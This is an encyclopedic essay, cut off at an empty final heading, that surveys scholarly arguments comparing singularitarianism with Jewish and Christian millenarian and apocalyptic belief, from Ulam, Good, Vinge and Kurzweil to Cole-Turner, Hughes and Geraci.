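# Singularitarianism as Millenarian or Religious Belief: What Scholars Have Argued

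## What do "singularitarian" and "millenarian" mean?

Singularitarianism is the belief that a technological Singularity is likely fairly soon and that people should act to make it go well. The Singularity is a predicted point when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee or control. Since the 1990s, historians, sociologists, theologians and scholars of religion have compared this belief with Jewish and Christian expectations of the end of the world. Critics have joked about a "rapture of the nerds", a reference to the Protestant teaching that Christ will suddenly take up believers before a time of disasters. The weaker form of this religious comparison is that singularitarianism is like a religion, and the stronger forms are that it descends from one or is one.

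### The Singularity from von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary, Stanislaw Ulam's *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, his friend and fellow mathematician, about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not go on as people know them. Later writers often quote the sentence as von Neumann's own, but the wording is Ulam's summary of their conversation. Ulam does not mention intelligent machines in the passage. The two men contributed the image of a limit, taken from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function is undefined, as 1/x is at zero.

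The British statistician I. J. Good added a mechanism. Good (1962) imagined teaching a machine how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical one, at which stage there would be "an explosive development in science". His better-known version, from 1965, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

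*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) tied the term "singularity" to the creation of superhuman intelligence. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought von Neumann had still been talking about ordinary progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, whether it came through computers, networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, or biology. He argued that human models of the future would fail at that point. He had "only analogies" for what would happen a month or two later, chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals, and he listed physical extinction among the possibilities.

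The American inventor Ray Kurzweil recast the Singularity as a long historical process moving in a good direction. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of the bestseller *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) derives it from exponential growth in information technology and describes it as a merger of people with their machines. He says that growth rates stay finite and that history appears to break only to people whom technology has not yet enhanced. He calls the new epoch "neither utopian nor dystopian". He also writes that people will live as long as they want, and that intelligence will afterwards spread from Earth until the universe "wakes up".

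The difference between Vinge's Singularity and Kurzweil's matters for later scholarship comparing the Singularity with religion. Vinge's is mainly a limit on what anyone can know, which bears little resemblance to heaven. Kurzweil describes in detail the world after the Singularity. The *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, on the web forum LessWrong, criticizes his Singularity as "more vaguely defined" than the arrival of machine superintelligence that earlier users of the term had in mind. Scholars who compare "the Singularity" with the Kingdom of God nearly always mean Kurzweil's version, or one close to it.

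### From believer to activist

Mark Plus, a member of a Californian circle of futurists who called themselves Extropians, coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for a person who believes in the concept of a Singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young self-taught writer on AI, wanted a word for a movement rather than an opinion. According to a passage preserved on the Alignment Forum, he asked Plus for "ownership of the word" and received it.

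Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, then openly changed the meaning. He defined a singularitarian as "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity", so merely thinking it possible or probable no longer qualified. He also set three further conditions. The person's ideas had to centre on the Singularity. The Singularity had to be for the whole of humanity, which excluded anyone who hoped to become the first superhuman and leave everyone else behind. And it had to be a natural event that people bring about with technology. He wrote that a reader who identified the Singularity with the Christian Armageddon was welcome to do so but should keep quiet about it, and that one who actually wanted to bring about Armageddon should use the name "Armageddonist". The same document has a section headed "Apotheosis", the Greek word for becoming a god, on the possibility of life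 "without bound, without end". The movement's founding text therefore tries to keep singularitarianism separate from religion, but also contains some of the language that later led scholars to connect the two.

The meaning of "singularitarian" gradually came to include safety. *LIST: Singularitarians*, the charter of a mailing list that opened in 1999, describes the shared aim as bringing about the Singularity "as fast as possible". Yudkowsky's definition does not contain the word "safely" either. But by the April 2001 revision, he was writing that he had once been sure superintelligence would be super-ethical, which he had taken to mean something like kindness, and that he now found the matter more complicated. Over the following years he turned from hastening powerful AI to working out how to make it friendly. The LessWrong glossary accordingly describes early singularitarianism as an activist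 stance aimed at a Singularity "for the benefit of humanity as a whole".

Kurzweil uses the word even more loosely. For him, a singularitarian is anyone who understands what the Singularity is and has thought about what it means for their own life, which requires neither activism nor caution. Outsiders have often treated Kurzweil's and Yudkowsky's followers as one group. The science journalist John Horgan admits in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that a 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because Horgan had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil.

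Singularitarianism is distinct from transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and weak memory. More (2001), a glossary by the Extropians' leader Max More, defines transhumanism as a family of "philosophies of life" that seek to carry the evolution of intelligence beyond its present human form. Neither definition requires a Singularity. A transhumanist may expect slow medical progress rather than a sudden break, and someone who expects superhuman machines may want to remain human.

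Uploading is the hypothetical copying of a person's mind into a computer. More's entry gives practical reasons for doing it, such as easier upgrades and a backup in case of accident. He calls it a "transfer" of personality, but philosophers dispute whether it would be a transfer or only a copy. If a person is a pattern of memories, values and habits, then whatever carries the pattern is that person, and uploading is a way to survive death. If not, the computer holds a very good likeness of somebody who has died. Hopes of immortality through uploading depend on the first view.

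### Eschatology, apocalypticism, millenarianism

Scholars of religion use "eschatology" as their broadest term for doctrines about the last things, such as the end of the world or the final state of humanity. An eschatology need not claim that the end is near. Most Christian churches, for example, teach that Christ will return but decline to say when.

Apocalypticism is the view that history is moving towards a final break between a corrupt present age and a new one. The word comes from the Greek for "unveiling". Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, point out that an apocalypse is properly a text, the written account of a divine revelation, and that only popular usage has made it mean the end of the world by any cause, including nuclear war. In the ancient texts, destruction makes way for something better, whereas "AI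 apocalypse" in a newspaper usually means destruction with nothing after it.

Millenarianism takes its name from the thousand years during which, in the Book of Revelation, Christ reigns with the risen martyrs. Scholars now use the term for the expectation of a sudden, collective and imminent change to a perfected world, whether or not it involves God or a thousand years. In *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957), the historian Norman Cohn used a stricter definition, under which believers must expect salvation to be collective, earthly, imminent, total and miraculous, meaning that supernatural agents cause it or help to. Kurzweil's Singularity could plausibly meet the first four conditions, but it fails the fifth unless "miraculous" is broadened to include the work of very powerful machines. Much of the later argument is about whether broadening it this way is fair.

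Christians have disagreed about whether Christ will return before or after the thousand years. Premillennialists hold that he returns first and begins the thousand years himself, typically after things have grown much worse. The Panacea Society, whose history Geraci and Robinson tell, expected such a return. Its founders gathered in Bedford, England, in 1919 around Mabel Barltrop, whom they believed to be the daughter of God. Its last member, who died in 2012, still expected Jesus to return and live with the faithful in the Garden of Eden, which she believed had stood in Bedford. Postmillennialists hold that Christ returns after the thousand years, so Christians must first build the kingdom by preaching and reform. The American revivalist Charles Finney told audiences in the 1830s that the millennium could reach the United States within three years if the church did its duty.

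These labels make little sense outside Christianity. In the 1990s Catherine Wessinger, a historian of religions, proposed two terms that do not depend on when Christ returns. In *catastrophic* millennialism, believers are pessimistic about humanity and think the present world is so corrupt that a superhuman power must destroy it before a better one can begin. The Branch Davidians, the group that died in the siege near Waco, Texas, in 1993, read the Book of Revelation this way and expected a violent conflict in the last days. In *progressive* millennialism, believers think people can perfect the world through their own work, under divine or superhuman guidance. The Oneida Community in nineteenth-century New York fits this description because its founder, John Humphrey Noyes, matched couples for their physical and spiritual qualities to breed people fit for the Kingdom of God. Wessinger allows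 that a progressive group may turn catastrophic if it is persecuted, and that some groups mix both outlooks from the start.

### Crockford's "technological millenarianism"

In *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, an entry in a scholarly dictionary of millenarian movements, Susannah Crockford (2021) defines technological millenarianism as the belief that new inventions will lead either to a golden age or to "the destruction of the human race". Like Christian millenarians, believers find fault with present conditions, but they look to technology for the remedy. She suggests reading the hopeful version as a form of postmillennialism, because people build the golden age themselves, and the fearful version as apocalyptic thinking.

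She states that she is using "millenarianism" in a "looser sense". Her definition does not require God, which many scholars would accept. It also does not require a perfected world, so a prediction that machines will exterminate humanity, with nothing to follow, qualifies. The definition does require a sudden change, which is in some tension with the postmillennial reading, because that reading rests on "gradual action in the present".

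The loose sense allows Crockford's entry to cover eugenics, the freezing of corpses for later revival, gene editing, the fear that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000, and the Raelians, a religion whose founder said he had met extraterrestrials and whose members claimed in 2002 to have cloned a baby. This breadth is useful in a survey, but knowing that a belief or group belongs to so broad a class tells us little about it. For example, people who feared the year-2000 bug could point to a specific fault in software dates, while the Raelians followed a prophet.

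An AI risk argument is an argument that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Many people who make such arguments reject the singularitarian label, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who Crockford herself says "rejects singularity predictions". Her definition still covers his warnings because it depends only on what a person predicts, not on the movement they belong to or the reasons they give.

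### Likeness, descent and function

Writers who call singularitarianism religious may be making any of three claims. The claim of *likeness* is that the singularitarian and religious stories share a structure, with elements such as a corrupt present, a sudden break and a transformed body. The claim of *descent* is that the singularitarian story came from the religious one, through people who passed it on. The claim of *function* is that both beliefs serve the same purpose for the people who hold them, such as easing the fear of death.

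Resemblance, descent and function can each occur without the other two, as examples involving eyes show. The round spot on some butterflies' wings looks like an owl's eye, but it did not evolve from one and cannot see. A blind cavefish has the shrunken remains of an eye under its skin, which descend from a working eye but neither look nor function like one. A bat finds its prey in the dark by sonar, much as an owl does by sight, using an organ that does not look like an eye and evolved separately.

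Writers on AI often combine claims about likeness, descent and function. Geraci and Robinson state that the popular-science claims of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Geraci had named "Apocalyptic AI", "borrow their structure" from Jewish and Christian apocalypticism. That phrase combines a claim of likeness ("structure") with a claim of descent ("borrow"). Elsewhere in the same introduction they write that scientists and engineers who advocate a future of immortal uploaded minds "have engaged in religious work", which is closer to a claim about function. All three claims may be correct, but each needs its own evidence. Comparing Kurzweil with the Book of Revelation can establish a likeness. To establish descent, a historian has to show how the pattern was passed on, through what people read or whom they learned from, and rule out that the two sets of writers developed it independently.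 Establishing function takes interviews, surveys or long observation of what the belief does in believers' lives.

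## How like the Rapture is the Singularity?

The phrase "rapture of the nerds" likens the Singularity to the Rapture, but people who use it seldom say which parts of the two are alike. Over thirty years, they have used the comparison to tease friends, dismiss a forecast and warn against billionaires.

### Where the phrase came from

Most writers credit the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod with the phrase "the Rapture for nerds". According to the SF Encyclopedia, a character in his novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) uses it to describe the Singularity. Shalizi's review of the book, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, gives the same wording, so the variant "of the nerds" is probably a later alteration. MacLeod does not claim to have invented the phrase. The novelist Charles Stross, who knows MacLeod, said in an online discussion, *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky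 and Newcomb, 2012), that MacLeod had picked it up elsewhere, but Stross had forgotten where. The earlier source remains unidentified.

The joke is older than the novel, and believers made it about themselves. In late 1996 the Extropians' mailing list carried a mock creed, Crosby's *A Protestation of Faith*. It begins "We believe in the Singularity Allmighty" and looks forward to "the insurrection of uploads" where Christians expect the resurrection of the dead. Another member, Lyle, wrote in earnest that whoever brought about the Singularity would know that the idea "has its roots in the Bible". A critic on the list warned that it could lead to "cultishness, and passivity".

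Yudkowsky (1996) answered the charge of "Singularity-worship" that December. He said he could understand why his view looked like "religious ecstasy" to the others, but that he had reached it by comparing minds stronger and weaker than his own, and "not from the tradition of the Apocalypse". He also could not see why anyone would take his view as a reason to sit back and wait, since he was urging people to create superhuman minds as soon as possible.

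His message also mentions *Godling's Glossary*, a comic dictionary of Extropian terms, so the glossary existed more than a year before MacLeod's novel. *The Singularity*, the Transhuman Page's undated collection of links, quotes the glossary's entry for the Singularity, which begins "The Techno-Rapture" and then describes a black hole in the Extropian worldview that lets out no light. The glossary's author may have added this entry later.

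### From in-joke to accusation

Science-fiction writers spread the phrase with some affection. The novelist Cory Doctorow, writing in Locus (2007), called it an apt name for a progressive version of the apocalypse, in which progress ends the human race "in rapture and joy". He and Stross had already used it as the title for a pair of linked novellas. They had "nicked" it from MacLeod, Doctorow wrote on his website, Craphound, in *Argosy Magazine (with Charlie Stross)* (2004). In 2012 they added a third part and published all three as a novel, *The Rapture of the Nerds*, a comedy about a man who hates technology and has to serve on a jury that decides which inventions to release. Neither author meant the phrase as an attack. In their online discussion, Doctorow spoke of "measured ambivalence", and Stross called himself "a skeptic, not a hater", adding that it would be kind of cool if everyone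 went off to "AI heaven" tomorrow. Canavan (2008) quotes Stross complaining about fellow novelists who used the Singularity as "magic pixie dust" that could do anything a plot required.

IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of a large professional society for electrical and electronics engineers, was less gentle in its June 2008 special report on the Singularity. According to the announcement carried by Nanowerk (2008), the editors wanted contributors without a stake in the matter, and most of the half-dozen people they invited had never publicly taken a side. But the announcement also speaks of "singularity dogma", so the editors themselves were hardly neutral. In his introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, Glenn Zorpette begins with the age-old yearning to transcend death and asks readers to bear it in mind as they consider "the creed of the singularitarians". He then says that people speak of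 "the rapture of the geeks" because of the hope of moving one's consciousness from body to body for ever. Zorpette is arguing from motive, which explains why somebody might want a Singularity but leaves open whether one will happen.

John Horgan's article in the report put the charge more bluntly, calling the Singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision" in a passage that The Dish's *The Singularity* (2008) reproduces. He credited the joke to MacLeod. Horgan found the yearning for transcendence understandable, but he wanted engineers to work on problems such as poverty and climate change. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) presents the Singularity as the result of following exponential growth to its logical conclusion, and calls the resulting story "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong". Unlike Horgan, he objects to the extrapolation, and his argument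 does not depend on a comparison with religion.

Some religious conservatives then used the comparison for their own purposes. First Things' *Singularity Watch*, a post from an American religious magazine, approvingly repeated the engineers' joke, along with a journalist's explanation of why he doubted that people now alive would live indefinitely: "Because we all know it's wrong." The radio preacher Harold Camping had predicted that the Rapture would come on 21 May 2011, and the press made fun of him as the day approached. Smith (2011), a commentary by the lawyer Wesley J. Smith for a conservative bioethics centre, complained that the same press had given the Singularity "very respectful coverage". Smith thought the two beliefs were similar enough to be treated alike. His list of parallels, in First Things' *The "Rapture" and the "Singularity" Have Much in Common*, includes a new age, immortal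 bodies and an end to suffering. It also compares the biblical lion that lies down with the lamb to a transhumanist hope of "uplifting" animals into moral agents.

In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) recalls debating Kurzweil in 2008 in front of hundreds of "true believers" and thinking them harmless. He changed his mind because of ChatGPT and Donald Trump. ChatGPT convinced him that AI was already transforming culture, and some of the world's richest men, who now hold some version of the belief, had grown close to a president who was promoting AI and cutting its regulation. Horgan recommends *More Everything Forever* (2025) by Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, which attacks plans for superintelligence, immortality and space colonies as both infeasible and undesirable. The book led him to see the Singularity cult as "a mutant manifestation of tech-fueled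 capitalism". Horgan still uses religious language, but his complaint is now about the power of billionaires to steer public policy, which would be just as serious if their beliefs looked nothing like the Rapture.

### What the joke asserts

The joke is that singularitarians expect an event, within the lifetime of people now living, that will lift some of them out of ordinary human existence and replace their ageing bodies with something that does not die. Everyone else will be left behind, and may fare badly. Those who go will be the nerds, who believed in it all along. Doctorow makes most of these points in an article on Kurzweil on the Lifeboat Foundation's website. He writes that anyone who is "pure and kosher" will live to see the flesh fall away and consciousness ascend to an immortal state. He adds that he still cannot tell whether the Singularity is a spiritual or a technological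 belief.

The joke also implies that people believe in the Singularity because they want it to be true, but comparing texts can test only whether the Singularity resembles the Rapture.

### Lindsey and Kurzweil, stage by stage

In *The Singularity and the Rapture*, Cole-Turner (2012), a theologian at Pittsburgh Theological Seminary, compares Kurzweil in detail with three American evangelicals whose books may together have sold more than 100 million copies. He focuses on Hal Lindsey, whose *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), written with Carole C. Carlson, treats the Bible as a timetable for the near future. Modern bestsellers are a better test of the comparison between the Singularity and the Rapture than ancient scripture would be, because the Rapture as Lindsey teaches it belongs to a fairly recent system of prophecy. Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial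 Imagination, 1626–2030*, traces it to John Darby, who began to preach it in the 1830s.

The table follows Cole-Turner's account of the two sequences. Each column lists its stages in order, but stages in the same row do not necessarily correspond.

| | Lindsey | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Already under way | Israel's rebirth in 1948 and crises in the Middle East | Accelerating progress in computing and AI |
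| Second | The Rapture: believers rise to meet Jesus in the air and receive new bodies | Uploading: people copy the contents of their minds and live on indefinitely |
| Third | The Tribulation: seven years that begin calmly and end in all-out war under the Antichrist | The Singularity: superhuman intelligence speeds up progress and spreads through the matter around it |
| Fourth | Jesus returns, the dead rise for judgment, and he reigns for 1,000 years of peace | Possibly "transcension": the intelligence of one region leaves the universe |
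| Fifth | A last revolt, which Christ defeats | Intelligence fills the entire universe |
| Last | Christ takes the atoms apart and makes a new heaven and earth | The intelligent universe creates other universes, and the process repeats |

The two columns differ most over the Rapture itself. In Lindsey's scheme, it comes early and spares believers the disasters that follow. Kurzweil's sequence has no Tribulation to escape, and no judgment or revolt. Cole-Turner identifies transcension, rather than the Singularity, as Kurzweil's counterpart to the Rapture. In this speculation, which Kurzweil borrowed from the futurist John Smart, a whole civilization's intelligence departs rather than a chosen few. Smith's list credits the Rapture with much that Lindsey places in the thousand years after the Tribulation, such as peace among animals, so "Rapture" in the joke stands for all the events of the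 last days.

The joke is accurate about the body, however, because both Lindsey and Kurzweil offer living readers a way out of bodily decline. Lindsey promises believers a "glorious new body" free of ageing, pain and decay, and adds that it will suit people with a weight problem. Kurzweil writes that after the Singularity "our mortality will be in our own hands". In Lindsey's account, believers all change in a moment, while people would undergo uploading one at a time.

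Cole-Turner puts more weight on the form of the two forecasts. He finds that Lindsey and Kurzweil both expect the changes to come within a generation and in distinct stages that people can know in advance.

The most telling of these similarities is the short deadline. In the Gospel of Matthew, Jesus says that "this generation will not pass away" before the end comes. Lindsey took this to mean the generation that saw the founding of Israel in 1948, and he allowed it about forty years, which gave his first readers until roughly 1988. Kurzweil's 2005 book predicts the Singularity for 2045. Cole-Turner observes that forecasters who set deadlines a few decades away risk being wrong, and that when a deadline passes, believers may keep their general faith and revise the details. The first Christians did this when the dead did not rise within a few decades of Jesus.

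Both forecasts have stages, but this is weaker evidence because almost any detailed prediction of a large change has stages, and so would a plan to settle Mars.

Lindsey and Kurzweil both claim to know the stages in advance, but on different grounds. Lindsey argues that ancient prophecies about Jesus came true in detail, so the remaining ones will too. Kurzweil extends curves of past technological growth. Both reason from a record of success, but anyone can measure whether computers are still improving at the predicted rate, while Lindsey's record depends on reading old texts as predictions of events that their Christian interpreters already knew about. Not all singularitarians claim to know the stages, since Vinge defines the Singularity as the point beyond which forecasts fail.

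### Who or what brings the change

Cole-Turner finds that Lindsey's Rapture and Kurzweil's Singularity differ mainly in what causes the transformation and what part humans play in it. For Lindsey, God causes it, and technology mostly makes things worse. He interprets the biblical fire and brimstone as nuclear weapons, for example. People barely understand the events, let alone direct them, and their one real choice is whether to accept Jesus. For Kurzweil, human-made technology brings about the Singularity.

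Cole-Turner warns against overstating this contrast. In Kurzweil's account, humans also step back once superhuman intelligence exists, while a greater power transforms the cosmos. The religious writers place that power at the beginning of history, as its creator, and Kurzweil places a "god-like intelligence" at the end, as a product of the cosmic process. This difference has practical consequences, because people who have yet to build a machine can build it differently or decide not to, options that Lindsey's readers do not have with God.

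Kurzweil is closer in mood to the two gentler evangelicals Cole-Turner discusses, Rick Warren and Rob Bell. Warren, who wrote *The Purpose Driven Life*, holds that God has planned everything for a purpose and that it is futile to speculate about the exact date of Christ's return. Bell, in *Love Wins*, expects God to renew this world rather than abandon it, with people as partners in the work. Both are sure of a good ending, and Cole-Turner sees the same assurance in Kurzweil's trust that the evolution of intelligence is good. He pairs Vinge, who thought superhuman intelligence might or might not be benevolent, with Lindsey, who sees a great power for evil at work in the universe.

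The pairing of Vinge with Lindsey is loose, because Lindsey never doubts who will win and claims to know the stages, which Vinge says nobody can know. Kurzweil sets out a timetable, as Lindsey does, and shares Warren's confidence, but Warren refuses to set dates. Cole-Turner thus finds real resemblances on several points, but no singularitarian in the comparison matches any of the preachers on all of them.

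### The singularitarians' own list of differences

James Hughes writes that most singularitarians angrily reject the comparison, and he reproduces a list of the differences they see. He found the list on Wikipedia in 2012 and presumed that a singularitarian had put it there, so it is anonymous and not an agreed statement of their position. In the list, the Singularity and the Rapture share millenarianism and transcendence but differ in ten ways: rationalism, naturalism, uncertainty of outcome, a human-caused event, an event whose nature depends on human action, no insider privilege, no religious trappings, no revenge against non-believers, no anthropomorphism, and evidence-based justification.

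Hughes is not neutral. He belongs to the left wing of transhumanism, and writes that libertarians and singularitarians pushed the left off the board of the World Transhumanist Association in a campaign that began in 2009. He cites no survey for his statements about what "most Singularitarians" expect, but he had known singularitarians for years when he made them.

The claim to *naturalism* holds up best, because nothing in Good's intelligence explosion or Kurzweil's growth curves requires a being outside nature. Hughes does accuse Yudkowsky's institute of "magical thinking" for hoping to build an AI that would protect humanity from other AIs, but he means that the project is unrealistic, not that it relies on anything supernatural. The claims to *rationalism* and *evidence-based justification* concern how good the arguments are, and a comparison with the Rapture cannot settle that.

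*Uncertainty of outcome* is true of the movement but much less true of Kurzweil, its most famous member. Vinge listed human extinction among the possibilities, and the computer scientist Hugo de Garis thinks runaway machines are the more likely result. Hughes says few singularitarians are as anxious as de Garis or as optimistic as Kurzweil. But Kurzweil says the universe's "destiny" is to be full of intelligence, and most people who make the joke have him in mind.

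People would cause the Singularity in the sense that they would build the machines, but whether it depends on their choices is more doubtful. According to Hughes, most singularitarians think the technology advances by itself and will not be stopped by wars, bans, energy crises or incompetence, much as religious millenarians think of prophetic history. Kurzweil points out that the trends he describes continued unhindered through past wars and depressions. Hughes allows one large exception. Some singularitarians believe that, although people cannot choose whether a Singularity comes, a small group of programmers could bring about paradise rather than catastrophe by making the first superintelligence friendly.

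The denial of *religious trappings* is only partly right. Kurzweil's book includes a joke photograph of himself as a street prophet of the end times, and the Extropians had their mock creed. These parodies show an awareness of the resemblance to religion, not worship. But some singularitarians sincerely welcome the resemblance. Hughes cites Smart, who compares his own forecast of a global mind with the "Omega Point", the union with God that the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin expected at the end of evolution. Singularitarians also differ over *anthropomorphism*. In 1996 Yudkowsky complained that whenever he read Vinge's descriptions of superhuman minds he could see only Vinge's own, and insisted that nobody can imagine a mind smarter than their own. Hughes reports that others attribute a very human virtue to friendly AIs, and are certain that they will treat ordinary humans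 with "godlike compassion".

Hughes presses hardest on *no insider privilege*. He writes that most singularitarians have a "Left Behind" expectation that they and other well-connected technical people will be among the lucky ones who merge with superintelligence. The phrase alludes to Tim LaHaye and Jerry B. Jenkins's novels about the people who remain on Earth after the Rapture. His strongest evidence comes from Hans Moravec, who writes that an entity that fails to keep up with its neighbours "is likely to be eaten", its matter and useful thoughts put to other ends. Moravec thinks this may be the routine fate of "humans who dally too long on slow Earth". Kurzweil's advice also favours some people over others, though more mildly. According to Silicon Valley Watcher's *Is the Singularity the Elite Geeks Version of the Rapture*, he told the audience at one of his talks that anyone who could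 avoid dying for another ten years or so would probably make it, which is easier for people with money and good doctors.

Yudkowsky's rule, by contrast, is that a Singularity must be for the whole of humanity, so one faction expects insiders to be privileged and another condemns the idea. Even Moravec's version differs from the Rapture in how it selects people. In Lindsey's account, Jesus takes those who believe in him, rich or poor. In Moravec's future, escape depends on access to technology, so a sceptic who uploads in time is saved, while a devout singularitarian who cannot afford to upload is lost. This makes the prospect unjust in a familiar, worldly way.

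The denial of *revenge against non-believers* holds up for the same reason. Damnation is a judge's punishment for a fault, and in Lindsey's account the risen dead face a judgment that settles their eternal destiny. Hughes calls Moravec's scenario "Tribulations and damnation for the late adopters", but Moravec's stragglers are not being punished for anything. Their robot descendants consume them for their useful material.

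## How closely do Moravec and Kurzweil follow ancient apocalypses?

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compares singularitarian forecasts with writings much older than Lindsey's, and most later work starts from his account. As a graduate student, he chose robotics as the science for a dissertation on religion, science and art because he thought robots were cool. In *Apocalyptic AI and the Stories Technology Tells with Robert Geraci*, an interview on the podcast Hunger for Wholeness, he recalls that the roboticists wrote about immortality and the resurrection of the dead, and that their books were "the most religious things I had read".

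His ancient texts date from the second century BCE to the first century CE, when Greeks and then Romans ruled the Jews. They include the Jewish apocalypses 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch, the letters of Paul, and the Book of Revelation. His main modern texts are Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

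Geraci's article *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) names three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. His 2010 book of the same name develops the comparison at length. In a later summary, Geraci and Robinson add a fourth feature, a dualistic universe, and list it first.

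### Moravec's starting point

Moravec, who worked on self-navigating robots at Carnegie Mellon University, based his forecasts of machine intelligence on an estimate of the brain's computing power. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from *Mind Children*, derives this estimate from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Ten times a second, the retina sends the brain about a million results, each indicating something like an edge or a movement. A computer needs about 100 instructions for each result, so the retina does the work of a billion instructions per second. The brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume. Moravec takes 10,000 as a compromise, which gives 10 trillion instructions per second for the brain. The cost of computing had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years, and at that rate a supercomputer would match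 the brain in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty. In *Robot* (1999), he expected machines to reach human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050.

The ancient seers Enoch and Ezra learn the future from visions and angels, not from this kind of reasoning. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) compares what the ancient and modern writers expect rather than how they came to expect it, and leaves aside whether the modern forecasts are plausible.

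### A divided world

In 4 Ezra, an angel tells the seer that the Most High has made "not one world but two". The present world is corrupt, and the righteous will inherit the one to come. In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity*, an excerpt from his 2022 book on AI in India and the United States, Geraci adds that apocalyptic writers divide heaven from earth and "us" from "them".

He finds the modern counterpart in a division between mind and body, which parallels the divisions between machine and biology and between software and hardware. *After Life* supports this reading. Moravec complains that protein is stable only in a narrow range of temperatures and pressures, and that neurons switch less than a thousand times a second while computer components switch billions of times. He argues that genetic engineering would not help much, because an engineered superhuman would still be "just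 a second-rate kind of robot". Moving the brain into a robot body would not help much either, because the brain itself is "our biggest handicap". He therefore asks whether there is a way to get the mind out of the brain, a question that makes sense only if a mind can exist apart from the brain it started in.

That is certainly a dualism, but it fits 4 Ezra poorly. The ancient division is moral, between an evil age and a good one, whereas Moravec's complaint that neurons are slow is not a moral one. His account has no devil and no children of darkness. Geraci himself notes that most apocalyptic believers objected only to the bodies of sinful humanity, not to bodies in general. The biblical scholar N. T. Wright goes further, according to Patheos' *Apocalypse Now and Not Yet*, and holds that the dualisms commonly attributed to Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought were never truly there.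 Moravec's impatience with flesh is closer to Plato, who has Socrates say in the *Phaedo* that the body gets in the way of knowledge.

### Alienation

In 1 Enoch, the righteous toil under the yoke of sinners and complain, "We hoped to be the head and have become the tail." Geraci thinks people could make such a complaint without being poor or persecuted. Even well-off Jews had to ask what had become of God's covenant with them if foreigners ruled the land. Death was the most visible sign that evil was in charge.

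As Geraci reads them, Moravec and Kurzweil see biology as the source of alienation because people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. He quotes Moravec's *Mind Children*, which calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of personal death. Moravec also complains that people may live to see superintelligent machines but be too stupid to understand them. He imagines future humans "staring stupidly" at the machines as they describe their discoveries in baby-talk.

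Geraci says these limits cause "despair" among the modern authors. But Moravec calls the prospect of being outclassed "disappointing", and he sounds eager for a future he may not get to take part in. Moravec and 1 Enoch both treat death as an outrage that will soon end, but most people mind dying, so the complaint by itself is weak evidence of an apocalyptic outlook. They also seek different remedies, since Moravec blames nobody and wants a better brain, whereas the righteous in 1 Enoch want justice for what human oppressors have done to them.

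### A new heaven and a new earth

Revelation describes "a new heaven and a new earth" without death, mourning or pain. Isaiah had used nearly the same words centuries earlier, but Geraci reads them as metaphor. In 1 Enoch and Revelation, the replacement of the cosmos is literal.

Moravec also describes a literal transformation of the universe. In *The Senses Have No Future* (1997), robots spread out from Earth and turn raw matter into machinery, and a second, faster wave turns the machinery into pure computation. The result is "a bubble of Mind expanding at near lightspeed". Moravec estimates its capacity using the physicist Jacob Bekenstein's limit on how much information a sphere of matter can hold. By this limit, the matter in one human body could store 10^45 bits. He thinks 10^28 bits would be enough to encode everyone now alive and their surroundings, so one body's worth of matter could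 hold 10^17 copies of the human world. Geraci quotes a similar passage from Kurzweil, in which the universe's "dumb" matter becomes "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence".

Moravec even predicts a resurrection. He expects minds "somewhere intermediate between Sherlock Holmes and God" to work out the past from the traces it left, and says entire histories, "with all their living, feeling inhabitants, will be resurrected in cyberspace". Revelation promises the dead life in a new world, but Moravec's dead relive the old one many times, sometimes accurately and sometimes in fictional variations, because a vast mind has taken a passing interest in them. He adds that suspecting we are living in such a replay "does not free us from the burdens of life".

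Those who do inhabit the new world also face hardships. *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec 1992) describes something like a free market, where minds trade their work for memory and computing time, and those that earn too little "shrink and disappear". An uploaded human would be at a disadvantage, like someone in a deep diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. Geraci calls the uploaded life a "new paradise", and he can point to Moravec's assurance in *Robot* that antisocial software "would sell poorly". But Moravec relies on customers to prevent evil, whereas in Revelation God abolishes it permanently. Kurzweil fits the ancient pattern better here because he trusts the growth of intelligence to be good.

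### Bodies fit for the new world

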